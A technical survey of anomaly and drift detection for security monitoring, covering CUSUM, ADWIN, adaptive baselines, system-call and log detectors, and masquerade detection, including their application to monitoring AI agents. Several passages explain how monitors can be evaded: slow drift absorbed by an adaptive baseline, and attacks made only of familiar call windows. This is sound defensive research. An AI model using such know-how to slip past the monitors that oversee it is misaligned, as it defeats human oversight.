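ADWIN needs a lot of data to detect changes in rare events. Suppose it monitors a value that is 1 if a session sends a file outside and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 sessions in each part of the window and $\delta = 0.2$, the default suggested by Gama and colleagues, the share of such sessions has to change by about ten percentage points before ADWIN detects it. Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% takes about 35,000 sessions in each part, and detecting a rise of 20 in a million takes about 72 billion. A bound that accounted for the low variance of rare events would need fewer. Even so, a drift detector run on a pooled log will mostly find changes in normal behaviour. Running a separate detector for each user or agent gives a better chance of finding one that misbehaves.

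When CUSUM detects a change, it only raises an alarm, whereas ADWIN also discards the older data. This is useful after a change of email tool but harmful after the start of a theft.

### Delay against false alarms

Raising the threshold $h$ reduces false alarms but slows detection. Raising the allowance $k$ also reduces false alarms, but slows detection of small changes. Without noise, CUSUM takes about $h/(\Delta-k)$ days to flag a lasting shift of size $\Delta$, and never flags one smaller than $k$.

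With noise, designers compare the average time to a false alarm with the average delay after a real change. JMP, a maker of statistical software, publishes these averages for CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, in units of the standard deviation, and for a Shewhart chart, which judges each value on its own:

| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Average samples until an alarm, Shewhart chart | Average samples until an alarm, CUSUM |
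|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 139 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

CUSUM has fewer false alarms here than the Shewhart chart and detects small shifts much sooner, though the Shewhart chart is slightly faster for very large shifts. CUSUM needs 139 samples to detect a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, which is more than four months at one sample a day.

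If false alarms have to be very rare, no detector can have a much shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) credits Gary Lorden with the first theory of the trade-off between false alarms and delay, in 1971. He showed that, among all detectors whose average time to a false alarm is at least $\gamma$, CUSUM's worst-case expected delay approaches the minimum as $\gamma$ grows. To first order, that minimum is $\ln\gamma / I$, where $I$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence of the change each sample provides on average. For normally distributed data, making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 4.6 samples of delay if the mean shifts by one standard deviation ($I = 0.5$), and about 74 if it shifts by a quarter of one.

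A monitor that runs for years raises many false alarms before any real change occurs. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) therefore also considers the detection delay of a detector that restarts after every false alarm. False alarms also increase with the number of users monitored. If an organisation runs JMP's version of CUSUM on one daily count for each of 4,000 users, it can expect about nine false alarms a day even if nobody's behaviour changes.

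In this theory, a false alarm is one raised when nothing has changed, so an alarm about a user's new project counts as a correct detection even though the reviewer finds no misbehaviour. Raising the threshold $h$ only delays such alarms, because if the expected count stays fixed, a lasting change larger than $k$ will eventually push the sum over any threshold.

### A baseline that follows the change

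One way to stop alarms about lasting harmless changes is to let the expected value follow the data. A common rule updates the baseline $m$ each day by moving it a fraction $a$ of the way towards the new count $x$:

$$m(t) = (1-a)\,m(t-1) + a\,x(t).$$

Gama and colleagues call this kind of rule gradual forgetting, because old data lose weight day by day. With $a = 0.1$, the last seven days carry slightly more than half of the weight. Suppose there is no noise and the monitor raises an alarm when today's count exceeds yesterday's baseline by more than 30 calls.

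If the count starts to rise by $s$ calls a day, the gap on day $t$ of the rise is

$$x(t) - m(t-1) = \frac{s}{a}\left(1-(1-a)^t\right).$$

The gap grows, then levels off at $s/a$, because the baseline eventually rises as fast as the count. For a rise of 2.9 calls a day, the limit is 29, which is too small to trigger the alarm. After 60 days, the agent makes 174 more calls a day than it did at the start, but the gap is still 29.

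A frozen baseline, which stays at the original level, would flag the same rise on day 11, when the count is 31.9 calls above that level. But it would flag the rise whether the agent was copying customer records or had more customers to serve.

The adaptive baseline does detect sudden changes. If the count jumped by 174 calls overnight, the gap would start at 174 and shrink by a tenth each day. The monitor would raise an alarm on each of 17 days and then stop, even if the agent kept making the extra calls. Reviewers who waited three weeks to read those alerts would find that the problem seemed to have gone away.

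Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found the same conflict in a simulation of five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten of the questions changed over time. The monitor summarised the group's answers as one number per step and raised an alarm when that number left a normal range. When the monitor calculated the range once, from steps 100 to 300, it raised repeated alarms while the agents were only learning the new answers. When it recalculated the range from the latest 200 steps, it mostly stayed silent.

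Helm and colleagues also prove that a lasting shift raises the chance of an alarm only until all the data in the window comes from after the shift. Alarms are then no more frequent than before the shift. CUSUM has the same weakness if its expected value comes from a moving window, although it keeps whatever it accumulated while the shift was entering the window. If its expected value is fixed, it accumulates legitimate change instead. The proof assumes that the values are independent and identically distributed while nothing is wrong, which Helm and colleagues concede was not true even in their simulation.

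An adversary could exploit a baseline that adapts. Helm and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch all harmful drift. The mixture argument makes this limit hard to avoid for a monitor that sees only unlabelled records, because harmful and legitimate change can produce the same records.

### What the remedies assume and cost

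Operators have several ways to limit what an adaptive baseline absorbs. The table shows their effect on the two noise-free examples, a rise of 2.9 calls a day and an overnight jump of 174 calls that turns out to be harmless. The alarm threshold is always a gap of 30 calls.

| Monitor | First alarm during the rise | Alarms after the harmless jump |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive baseline, $a = 0.1$ | Never | For 17 days |
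| Fast baseline ($a = 0.1$) compared with a slow one ($a = 0.01$) | Day 21 | For 172 days |
| Comparison with peers, if the agent changes alone | Day 11 | Until its peers catch up |
| Comparison with peers, if all change together | Never | None |
| Frozen baseline | Day 11 | Until somebody replaces the baseline |
| Adaptive baseline with a limit of 60 calls on its total movement | Day 30 | Until somebody approves the new level |

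Running a slow and a fast baseline together works because the slow one still reflects the earlier level after the fast one has adapted to the new one. Gama and colleagues describe a related pair of models, one trained on a long history and the other on a short recent window, which signals drift when the recent model becomes more accurate. Measuring accuracy requires labels, so a monitor without them has to compare the baselines directly. This comparison assumes that harmful change happens faster than the slow baseline adapts. With the settings in the table, it never flags a rise of less than a third of a call a day. Because the slow baseline takes so long to adapt, a harmless jump also causes almost six months of alarms.

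Peer comparison measures an agent against the current behaviour of similar agents or users, for example their median count, instead of against its own past. It copes well with changes that affect everybody, such as a new tool or a busy season. It requires real peers, which are hard to find for the only database administrator in a company, and it assumes that most of the peers are behaving properly. Any agent with a legitimate but unusual task will keep raising alarms.

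A frozen reference set is a collection of past sessions that the detector uses for comparison and does not update. It cannot absorb later misbehaviour, but any misbehaviour already in the set counts as normal. Its main drawback is that it becomes outdated, so alarms about legitimate change accumulate until somebody renews it. Whoever renews it has to check the new sessions for misbehaviour first. Replacing the set every quarter with unchecked sessions from the log turns it into an adaptive baseline that updates four times a year.

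A limit on total change lets the baseline follow small movements until they add up to too much, after which a person must review the change. In the example, the baseline may move 60 calls a day from the last approved level. It reaches that limit on day 30, when the agent is making 87 extra calls a day. This works only if harm below the limit is tolerable and the reviewer can tell growth from misbehaviour, which again takes a label. Since many agents' activity does grow, a tight limit creates a steady load of reviews, and a reviewer who approves them all by habit removes the protection.

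## Experiments on system calls and machine logs

Most of the calculations so far assumed a recall and a false positive rate. To measure these rates, researchers record a system in normal use, record it again during attacks or faults, and run a detector over both sets of records. They began with the system calls of Unix programs in the 1990s and later added the logs of large computer clusters.

### Storing short runs of system calls

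A program's code rarely changes, so its normal runs produce a limited number of short system-call sequences. An attack that makes the program do something new is likely to produce a sequence that never occurred in those runs. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues built a detector on this idea in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They designed it for programs that run with full privileges, because an intruder who takes over one can do the most damage.

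A later version of the method, called stide (sequence time-delay embedding), slides a window along each normal trace and stores every distinct run of calls that it finds. Suppose that the window is three calls long and the normal trace is

`open read mmap mmap open read mmap close`

where `mmap` makes a file available in memory. The trace has six windows, but `open read mmap` occurs twice, so the detector stores five:

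- `open read mmap`
- `read mmap mmap`
- `mmap mmap open`
- `mmap open read`
- `read mmap close`

It then checks a new trace against the store:

`open read mmap open read mmap close`

Of the five windows in this trace, only `read mmap open` is missing from the store. This may be harmless. The new trace has a single `mmap` where the old one had two in a row, perhaps because the program had less to load.

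Forrest and colleagues originally stored pairs of calls and the distance between them, such as "`mmap`, two places after `read`". One of the 11 pairs in the new trace is unseen, because `open` never came two places after `read` in the normal trace. Matching pairs is a looser test than matching windows, since a window can be new even if every pair in it has occurred in the normal trace.

Their main test was on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 artificial messages, chosen to cover as many normal variations as possible, and recorded over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the recordings contained only about 1,500 distinct pairs. In other Unix programs, roughly 5% to 32% of the pairs were absent from the sendmail set, so the method easily told them apart from sendmail.

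Attacks produced a much smaller share of unseen pairs. In three of four successful attacks, on sendmail and the printing program lpr, between 1.4% and 4.2% of the pairs were unseen. In the fourth, which used an old mail alias to overwrite files, only 0.3% were. A mail-forwarding loop, which is a configuration mistake rather than an attack, reached 1.8%. The score therefore measured how unusual a session was and was a poor guide to how harmful it was.

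Forrest and colleagues built their store of normal behaviour from every normal variation they could think of. They set no alarm threshold and did not measure false alarms. They expected to miss attacks in which the program makes only its usual calls. They also expected to miss intruders who log in with a stolen password, and suggested using profiles of human users to detect them. Their detector did not account for changes in normal behaviour.

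In *Lightweight Intrusion Detection for Networked Operating Systems*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji replaced pairs with whole windows of ten calls. Sendmail's normal behaviour produced 1,318 distinct windows, which took up 9,085 bytes. For each unseen window, they also counted the positions in which it differed from the closest stored one. In the example above, `read mmap open` differs from `read mmap mmap` in one position out of three. The attack through the mail alias could not be detected with windows shorter than six calls, but beyond that length the window size made little difference.

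Hofmeyr and colleagues also recorded lpr in live use, collecting 2,766 print jobs on 77 machines at MIT over two weeks. They could rule out the only attack they knew of, because it needed about 1,000 print jobs in quick succession and the system never handled more than 200 a day. The data could still contain unknown attacks. They found few new windows after the first 1,000 jobs, but two weeks is too short to show whether the store would still match normal behaviour a year later.

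### Four models compared

*Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls* (Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter, 1999) tested whether a more elaborate model of the same data would do better. It compared four models on system calls from eight programs, including sendmail, lpr and login. The attacks included buffer overflows, programs with hidden back doors, and attacks that exhaust a machine's memory or network connections.

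The first model is stide with windows of six calls. It raises an alarm when the number of unseen windows among the last 20 reaches a threshold. The second, t-stide, also counts a window as unseen if it makes up less than 0.001% of the training data, to test whether rare windows are suspicious. The third, RIPPER, learns rules that predict the last call in a window from the earlier ones, and counts violations of the more reliable rules.

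The fourth was a hidden Markov model, which describes a program as moving between states that the log does not record. In state $z$ the program makes system call $x$ with probability $B(z,x)$, and it then moves to state $z'$ with probability $A(z,z')$. If $a(z)$ is the probability of starting in state $z$, the probability of a trace is a sum over all the paths the program could have taken through its states:

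$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_T)=\sum_{z_1,\ldots,z_T} a(z_1)\,B(z_1,x_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}A(z_{t-1},z_t)\,B(z_t,x_t).$$

Long traces have low probability under this formula even when nothing is wrong. Warrender and colleagues therefore judged each call separately and flagged it if the model could produce it only through a very improbable state change or output. Most of their models had 40 states, about one for each system call the program used.

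A hidden Markov model can accept sequences that stide would flag. For example, it accepts the test trace above, which has a single `mmap`, if one state produces `mmap` and can either repeat or lead to a state that produces `open`. Warrender and colleagues found that in their data, windows that were unseen only because of a different number of repetitions were always false alarms.

For each model they picked a threshold that gave an average recall above 95%:

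| Model | Average recall | False alarms | Training time on the largest data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| stide | 96.9% | Similar to RIPPER and the hidden Markov model | A few hours |
| t-stide | 96.9% | Consistently more | A few hours |
| RIPPER | 95.3% | Similar to stide and the hidden Markov model | A few hours |
| Hidden Markov model | 96.9% | Lowest on average, but not for every program | About two months |

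The evaluation made high recall easier to achieve. An attack counted as detected if it raised an alarm at any point, and the lpr attack consisted of 1,001 print jobs. A detector that flagged one print job in 1,000 at random would have had a 63% chance of catching it. Warrender and colleagues also chose the thresholds after seeing which attacks each one caught, and that requires labels.

They measured false alarms per window, or per call for the hidden Markov model. Since a typical trace had around a thousand calls, they considered a rate of one in 1,000 far too high for practical use. Even at one in 100,000, the 35.6 million normal calls in the sendmail test data would produce about 360 false alarms.

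T-stide did badly because some programs are so repetitive. One long trace of a screen-locking program consisted mostly of the same five calls, repeated. When a few windows make up most of the training data, many ordinary windows fall below any fixed frequency threshold, so t-stide treats them as suspicious. Any detector that scores rarity over a pooled log could have the same problem if one busy program or user produces most of the entries.

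Results depended more on the program than on the model. False positive rates differed by orders of magnitude between programs and were highest for sendmail, the most complex program, and for lpr at the University of New Mexico. The same lpr program produced fewer false alarms at MIT. Warrender and colleagues suspected that this was because the New Mexico data covered 15 months rather than two weeks, and so included more changes in user behaviour and network configuration. Such changes would be concept drift, but the two sites also had different users and networks, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of drift from those of site differences.

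They concluded that the choice of which data to monitor matters more than the choice of how to model it. They had few data sets and did not estimate the error in their results, so the ranking of the three best models is uncertain. The evidence that elaborate models added little is stronger, since two months of training produced at best a modest improvement.

### Covering a session with pieces of old ones

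Stide needs a fixed window length. Marteau (2017), in *Sequence Covering for Efficient Host-Based Intrusion Detection*, avoids this choice by asking how few pieces of past sessions suffice to rebuild a new one. If a session $s$ has $|s|$ calls and the smallest number of pieces is $c$, its similarity to the normal data is

$$\frac{|s|-c+1}{|s|}.$$

The score is 1 if the whole session occurs somewhere inside a normal one, and $1/|s|$ if every call has to be a separate piece. To find the pieces, the algorithm takes the longest run from the start of the session that occurs in the normal data, then the longest such run from where that one ended, and so on. Marteau proves that this gives the fewest possible pieces.

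The test trace from the stide example needs two pieces, `open read mmap` and `open read mmap close`. It has seven calls, so its similarity is (7 − 2 + 1)/7, or 0.86. Marteau suggests a threshold of 0.97 for system calls, so the trace would count as anomalous. A session of 462 calls could consist of up to 14 pieces and still count as normal. The method therefore tolerates a few odd transitions in a long session, so it could also miss a short attack inside an otherwise normal one.

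Marteau tested the method on 81 sendmail traces from the University of New Mexico and on ADFA-LD, a newer collection from the Australian Defence Force Academy. ADFA-LD has 833 normal traces for training, 4,373 more for testing, and 746 traces of six kinds of attack on a patched Linux system. The method had an AUROC of 0.84 when trained on the 833 normal traces and 0.96 after Marteau added 1,000 more normal traces.

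The second figure overstates how well the method works. At each step, Marteau took the test traces that he knew to be normal, moved the 100 with the lowest similarity into the training data, and measured the AUROC on the rest. The detector learned from these traces, but moving them also removed the most likely false alarms from the test. The procedure also requires labels, because without them the traces with the lowest similarity would include attacks, and the detector would learn to accept them. The sendmail result has the same flaw. Its AUROC rose from 0.81 to 1.0 as the share of normal traces used for training grew from 10% to 38%.

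Of the 746 attack traces, the method missed 32 that occurred in full inside normal training traces and so had a perfect similarity of 1. Stide would miss them too, because every window in such a trace is also in its store, whatever the window length. A detector that checks only whether an order of calls has occurred before cannot catch these attacks, but another detector could still flag a trace for being rare or unusually short. Marteau's claim that any algorithm that learns from past data would fail on them is therefore slightly too strong.

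Another 11 attack traces consisted of just two pieces of normal traces. With more training data, some of these also exactly matched part of a single normal trace, and the AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.971. Adding normal data usually reduces false alarms, but it can also make attacks harder to detect.

Other methods did no better on ADFA-LD in the results Marteau collected. One hidden Markov model detected every attack at a false positive rate of 12.69%. At the base rate of 20 in a million used earlier, only about one in 6,300 of its alerts would be real.

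### Predicting the next log entry

Machine logs consist of messages written by programmers rather than system calls from a fixed list. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to adapt sequence detection to these logs. A parser first replaces each message with an event type, so "Received block 17 of size 512" and "Received block 23 of size 900" become the same event.

DeepLog then trains a recurrent network on normal sessions. The network reads events one at a time, keeps a running summary, and uses the preceding events (ten by default) to estimate the probability that each event type comes next. DeepLog flags an event as anomalous if its type is not among the $g$ most likely. A separate model checks the values that the parser removed, such as the time an operation took.

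Suppose that, after a file block has arrived, the network predicts the following:

| Next event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Another block arrives | 0.70 |
| The system stores the block | 0.25 |
| The system deletes the block | 0.04 |
| The system reports an error | 0.01 |

DeepLog flags a deletion with $g = 2$ but accepts it with $g = 3$. The rule uses only an event's rank, so it works less well where behaviour is varied. If six events are equally likely to come next, a detector with $g = 2$ flags four of them, even though each occurs one time in six. Raising $g$ prevents these false alarms but also makes the detector accept very improbable events where only one event normally follows.

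One flagged event is enough to flag a whole session, so here too, longer normal sessions are more likely to be flagged by mistake. HDFS, the file-system log used in the main test of DeepLog, averages only about 19 messages a session. At that length, if false alarms were independent and occurred once per 1,000 messages, about 2% of normal sessions would be flagged.

DeepLog reported an F1 of 0.96 on HDFS. *LogBERT* (Guo, Yuan and Wu, 2021) replaced the recurrent network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models. LogBERT hides random events in a session and predicts them from the events on both sides, whereas DeepLog predicts each event only from those before it. LogBERT flags the session if too many of the hidden events are not among its most likely predictions. Training also pulls the numerical summaries of normal sessions towards a common centre. Later events give the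 network more context, but waiting for them delays detection, which is a drawback if the aim is to stop an attack in progress.

### Logs that are too easy

High scores on HDFS mean little if a much simpler detector can get them too. According to *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* (2023), HDFS and BGL are the two logs that researchers in this field use most. HDFS comes from more than 200 rented Amazon machines that ran data-processing jobs, and BGL from a Blue Gene/L supercomputer with 131,072 processors at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), a literature review, gives the sizes of both:

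| Collection | What is labelled | Number | Share anomalous | Kind of anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sendmail traces, as Marteau used them | Program runs | 81 | 16% | Attacks |
| ADFA-LD | Program runs | 5,952 | 12.5% | Attacks |
| HDFS | Sessions, one per file block | 575,061 | 2.9% | System faults |
| BGL | Single messages | 4,747,963 | 7.3% | System faults |

*A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets Used for Evaluation of Sequence-based Anomaly Detection Techniques* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examines how anomalies differ from normal records in six common data sets, including HDFS, BGL and ADFA-LD. It also tests simple detectors, such as ones that flag sessions of unusual length or event types absent from the training data. It concludes that most of the anomalies do not appear as changes in the order of events, and that high detection rates on these data do not require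 advanced methods. A good score on such logs is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned anything about the order of events.

*Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* (2026) shows how repetitive the HDFS logs are. It represents each session as a count vector, which records how often each event type occurs but not in what order. The 575,061 sessions have only 589 different count vectors, so each vector occurs almost 1,000 times on average. Even when order is included, 98.09% of the sessions have the same complete sequence of event types as at least one other session.

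This repetition makes random splits misleading. Researchers often assign sessions to training and test data at random, and under one such split of HDFS, 99.95% of the test sessions had the same count vector as some training session. For BGL, cut into windows of 100 messages, the share was 88.39%. If the training sessions are labelled, a detector could be right almost every time on HDFS by looking up the label of the matching session, unless normal and anomalous sessions share the same counts. *Protocol-Sensitive Evaluation of Log Anomaly Detection* reports that a chronological split, or one that keeps related sessions together, reduces this overlap.

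A random split also hides drift. Suppose a software update in June adds a new event type. If the training data include sessions from July, the detector has already been trained on the new event when it is tested on a session from June. In real use, it would have been trained on data from before the update and would probably have raised an alarm. *Try with Simpler* (2023), which tests an improved version of an old statistical method on three public and two industrial logs, warns that this kind of data leakage lets detectors avoid the problem of unseen events.

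Le and Zhang (2022), in *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning*, tested how the evaluation setup affects the results of five deep detectors, including DeepLog. They used HDFS logs and three supercomputer logs, including BGL. The detectors generally performed worse when trained only on logs recorded before the test data than when the logs were split at random. Performance also depended on how the logs were divided into sessions and on the share of anomalies. Le and Zhang concluded that none of the detectors always works well and that log-based anomaly detection remains unsolved.

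They also put wrong labels into the training data and found that even a small share could reduce performance. For a detector like DeepLog, which trains only on normal data, a wrong label means that an anomalous session is included as normal. Parser errors also reduced performance, because a detector that takes event types as input has no access to the original wording.

BGL is particularly hard to split into sessions because it has no identifier that links messages from the same job. *Improving log-based anomaly detection through learned adaptive filter* (2025) therefore uses sliding windows, and counts a sequence as anomalous if it contains at least one alert message. Under this rule, window length changes the base rate of anomalies, because merging a normal window with an anomalous neighbour produces a single anomalous window. Since precision depends on the base rate, two papers that use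 different window lengths can report different precision for the same detector on the same log.

*Speed and Performance of Parserless and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Methods* (2023) argues for judging single messages in logs such as BGL. This avoids artificial sessions, but the test no longer involves the order of messages. Researchers who want harder sequences can use ADFA-LD, which *A Comprehensive Study of Machine Learning Techniques for Log-Based Anomaly Detection* says has been recommended because its anomalies are more complex to detect. Marteau's 32 hidden attacks suggest that some of these anomalies cannot be detected from the order of calls alone.

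### What a replayed log leaves untested

A fixed log lets researchers run several detectors on the same records and check which attacks each one misses. It is also the easiest way to find out that a complicated detector is no better than a simple one. The main limitation is that a good result is weak evidence of precision at a realistic base rate of attacks.

A detector could score perfectly on ADFA-LD and still produce alerts that are nearly all false in use. The dataset has 4,373 normal test traces. If a detector flagged none of them, and the traces were a random sample of normal behaviour, the rule of three would put its false positive rate below about 0.07% with 95% confidence. That limit is almost 40 times the 0.0018% that the earlier example required for half the alerts to be real. At a base rate of 20 in a million, a detector with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 0.07% would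 have a precision of about 3%.

HDFS has about 558,000 normal sessions, so a detector with a false positive rate of 0.0018% would flag about ten of them. But many of these sessions are copies of one another, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent sessions. A detector that uses only count vectors makes at most 589 different decisions on the whole log, and one mistake can produce thousands of false alarms or none.

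The logs can also test only drift that occurred during recording. LogHub, the public collection that distributes both logs, lists less than two days of records for HDFS and about seven months for BGL. A chronological split of HDFS can show how a detector trained on one day's sessions performs on the next day's, but not how it would perform over a year of updates and new users. Testing detectors that keep learning requires longer records, ideally with the dates of changes.

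Replaying old logs does not test how attackers would respond to the detector. The attackers behind the ADFA-LD traces were not trying to imitate the 833 normal ones, and a disk fault in HDFS involves no attacker. An intruder who knows that the defender uses stide can look for an attack made up only of familiar windows. The 32 traces show that such attacks occur even when the attacker is not trying to evade detection. Recall measured on old attacks may therefore overstate recall against an adversary who adapts.

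## Experiments on the command histories of human users

People are less predictable than programs, because no code limits what they can type next. Researchers have mostly used command histories to look for masqueraders, people who use somebody else's account, perhaps with a stolen password or at an unattended terminal. Each user has a separate baseline, usually called a profile.

### Fifty users and forty artificial intrusions

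Records of real masquerades are hard to obtain, so Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001), in *Computer Intrusion*, made artificial ones. They recorded the first 15,000 commands of about 70 Unix users. Some users reached that number in a few days, and others took several months. The records included commands run by scripts as well as typed ones.

The researchers chose 50 users at random as victims and used the other 20 as masqueraders. They cut each victim's history into 150 blocks of 100 commands. The first 50 blocks were the training data and, as far as they knew, contained only the victim's own commands. They inserted blocks from the masqueraders into the remaining 100, which were the test data. A masquerader had a 1% chance of appearing after each block without one and, once present, an 80% chance of staying for the next block. This produced 40 intrusions, which made up just under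 5% of the test data. Half of them lasted four blocks or fewer, and 21 victims had no intrusions. The researchers who ran the detectors did not know where the intrusions were.

They compared six methods. Recall here is the share of inserted blocks that a method flagged:

| Method | What makes a block suspicious | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new to the user and rare among other users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
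| Bayes one-step Markov | Unfamiliar transitions from one command to the next | 69.3% | 6.7% |
| Hybrid multistep Markov | Commands that fit another user's habits better, judged mostly from the ten preceding commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | The block compresses poorly when added to the user's past commands | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence matching | Runs of ten commands that resemble none of the user's past runs | 36.8% | 3.7% |
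| IPAM | Few commands are among the four predicted as most likely | 41.1% | 2.7% |

The first four methods were meant to have a false positive rate of 1%, but none achieved it. Since the actual rates differ, the recall figures cannot be used to rank the methods. When Schonlau and colleagues varied the thresholds, the best methods had a recall of about 30% at a false positive rate of 1% and about 70% at 5%. Uniqueness, the simplest method to compute, did best at rates between those two.

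False alarms often came in long runs, as one would expect if a user had started a new task. The inserted blocks tended to trigger either all of the first four methods or none, so combining these methods would have caught few of the difficult intrusions.

### Rare commands and unfamiliar transitions

Almost half of the distinct commands in the training data came from only one user each. The uniqueness method relies on such commands to tell users apart. For user $u$ and a block of $n$ commands, in which command $k$ occurs $n_k$ times, the score is

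$$x_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_k W_{uk}\left(1-\frac{U_k}{U}\right)n_k,$$

where $U$ is the number of users and $U_k$ the number who used command $k$ in training. The weight $W_{uk}$ is 1 if the command is new to the user. If it is familiar, the weight is minus the user's share of everybody's use of that command.

Suppose 90 of the 100 commands in a block are ones that all 50 users type, so they contribute nothing to the score. Another six are `troff`. Ten users type it, and this user accounts for half of its use, so the six contribute −0.5 × 0.8 × 6 = −2.4. The last four are `netstat`, which is new to this user, but five others have used it, so the four contribute 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. The score is (3.6 − 2.4)/100 = 0.012, far below the threshold of 0.2319. Because a new command adds at most 0.01 and a familiar one never raises the score, a block needs at least 24 new commands to trigger an alert. A masquerader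 who uses only common commands will therefore probably go unnoticed.

The Bayes one-step Markov method also takes the order of commands into account. It estimates the probability that user $u$ types command $k$ immediately after command $j$ as

$$p_{ujk} = \frac{N_{ujk}+v_{uj}\,q_{uk}}{N_{uj}+v_{uj}}.$$

Here $N_{ujk}$ is how often $k$ followed $j$ in training, $N_{uj}$ is how often anything followed $j$, and $q_{uk}$ is the user's overall frequency of $k$. A larger $v_{uj}$ moves the estimate closer to that overall frequency. Suppose `ls` followed `cd` 120 times out of 200 and made up 10% of the user's commands. If $v_{uj}$ is 10, the estimate is 121/210, or 58%. A command that never followed `cd` still gets a small probability, so one new transition cannot rule the user out.

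The method then compares two explanations of the block. The first is that the commands follow the user's usual transitions, and the second is that somebody with unknown habits typed them, with each command independent of the one before. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the block's probability under the second explanation to its probability under the first. The alert threshold differs between users but averages zero, the score at which the two explanations fit equally well.

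One intrusion shows how the methods differ. A masquerader in user 9's account repeated `sed`, `ln` and `sh` for about 700 commands. User 9 had used all three, but had never typed `ln` after `sed` or `sh` after `ln`, so the scores of the transition methods rose. The uniqueness and compression scores fell because the commands were familiar and repetitive.

### Naive Bayes and the effect of updating

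Maxion and Townsend (2002), in *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines*, got better results on the same data with a method that ignores order. Naive Bayes, a standard method for sorting texts by topic, treats every command as an independent draw. The probability that user $u$ types command $c$ is

$$P_{c,u} = \frac{N_{c,u}+\alpha}{L_u+\alpha A},$$

where $N_{c,u}$ is the number of times the command occurs in the user's training data, $L_u$ is the length of those data, and $A$ is the number of distinct commands. The constant $\alpha$, here 0.01, keeps the probability of a new command above zero. Multiplying the probabilities of all 100 commands gives the probability of the block. The detector computes this once for the user and once for the other 49 users pooled together, and raises an alert if the ratio of the first to the second is too low.

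If there are 800 distinct commands, one that the user has never typed has a probability of 0.01/5,008, or about 1 in 500,000. If that command makes up 1% of what the others type, a single occurrence shifts the ratio against the user by a factor of about 5,000. But a command that nobody typed in training has a probability of 0.01/5,008 for the user and 0.01/245,008 for the others, so each occurrence shifts the ratio in the user's favour by a factor of 49. A masquerader who runs a program with an invented name would therefore look more like the victim each time. *A Survey of Insider Attack Detection Research* (Ben Salem, Hershkop and Stolfo) mentions a later study by Killourhy and Maxion of how naive Bayes handles commands it has never seen.

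Maxion and Townsend ran the detector with a fixed baseline and with one that they updated to follow changes in behaviour. The test data contained 4,769 normal blocks and 231 inserted ones:

| Baseline | Recall | False positive rate | Inserted blocks flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 66.2% | 4.6% | about 153 | about 219 |
| Updated | 61.5% | 1.3% | about 142 | about 62 |

Updating removed about 157 false alarms but lost about 11 detections, which raised precision from 41% to 70%. Precision was this high only because almost one test block in 20 was an intrusion. At the earlier base rate of 20 in a million, only about one alert in 1,060 would be a real intrusion, even with updating.

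The updated detector missed about 89 inserted blocks, and an update rule that relies on the detector's classifications adds such blocks to the victim's baseline. Sen (2014), in *Using instance-weighted naive Bayes for adapting concept drift in masquerade detection*, found that missed intrusions in the training data badly affect conventional update rules. Sen's rule weights every block instead of accepting or rejecting it, and did better than the others when malicious blocks numbered more than 5% of benign ones. In the Schonlau data, the proportion is just below 5% overall, but 24 of one victim's 100 blocks were inserted. If the detector missed them all, they would equal 32% of that victim's own blocks.

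Excluding suspicious data from the baseline can also cause false alarms. Schonlau and colleagues updated the compression method only with data that had raised no alarm. This lowered the average scores in the training data and therefore the threshold, so normal variation began to look like an intrusion. Updating improved the uniqueness and hybrid methods but made compression and sequence matching worse.

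Yung's method, in *Using Self-Consistent Naive-Bayes to Detect Masquerades*, estimates the probability that each block is a masquerade instead of making a yes-or-no decision. It then updates the baseline accordingly and repeats both steps until the probabilities and the baseline are consistent. In the results Ben Salem and colleagues collected, its recall is 75% at a false positive rate of 1.3%. The method can revise a block's probability using later blocks, but this is less useful for stopping an intruder who is still logged in.

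An organisation that compares each user with 49 others must pool everyone's command histories and retrain the detector as people join and leave. Ben Salem and colleagues report that Wang and Stolfo found that training on only the user's own commands worked about as well.

### Why some users were hard to tell apart

The Schonlau data are poorly suited to explaining errors because different victims faced different masqueraders. Maxion and Townsend therefore ran a second experiment in which every user faced the same test. They trained a detector for each user on that user's first 5,000 commands and tested it on the first 5,000 commands of each of the other 49 users. This gave 2,450 foreign blocks per victim. The detectors flagged 62.8% of the foreign blocks, with a false positive rate of 4.6%.

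The most successful masquerader, user 38, went undetected in 67% of blocks. About 70% of this user's training data consisted of command sequences that at least ten users shared. The longest shared sequence had 49 commands and occurred in the data of 18 users, so a script probably generated it. The amount of shared material explained 52% of the variation in how well users passed for others. Maxion and Townsend recommend removing such scripts from the data.

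Users whose command frequencies were close to the average were the easiest to impersonate. For user 12, the detector missed 60% of blocks from other users. It caught every attempt to impersonate user 30 and never mistook user 30 for anyone else, but `tcsh`, `rshd` and `rdistd` made up 99.6% of this user's training data. That looks more like an automated job than a person typing, so the perfect score does not show that the detector can recognise people.

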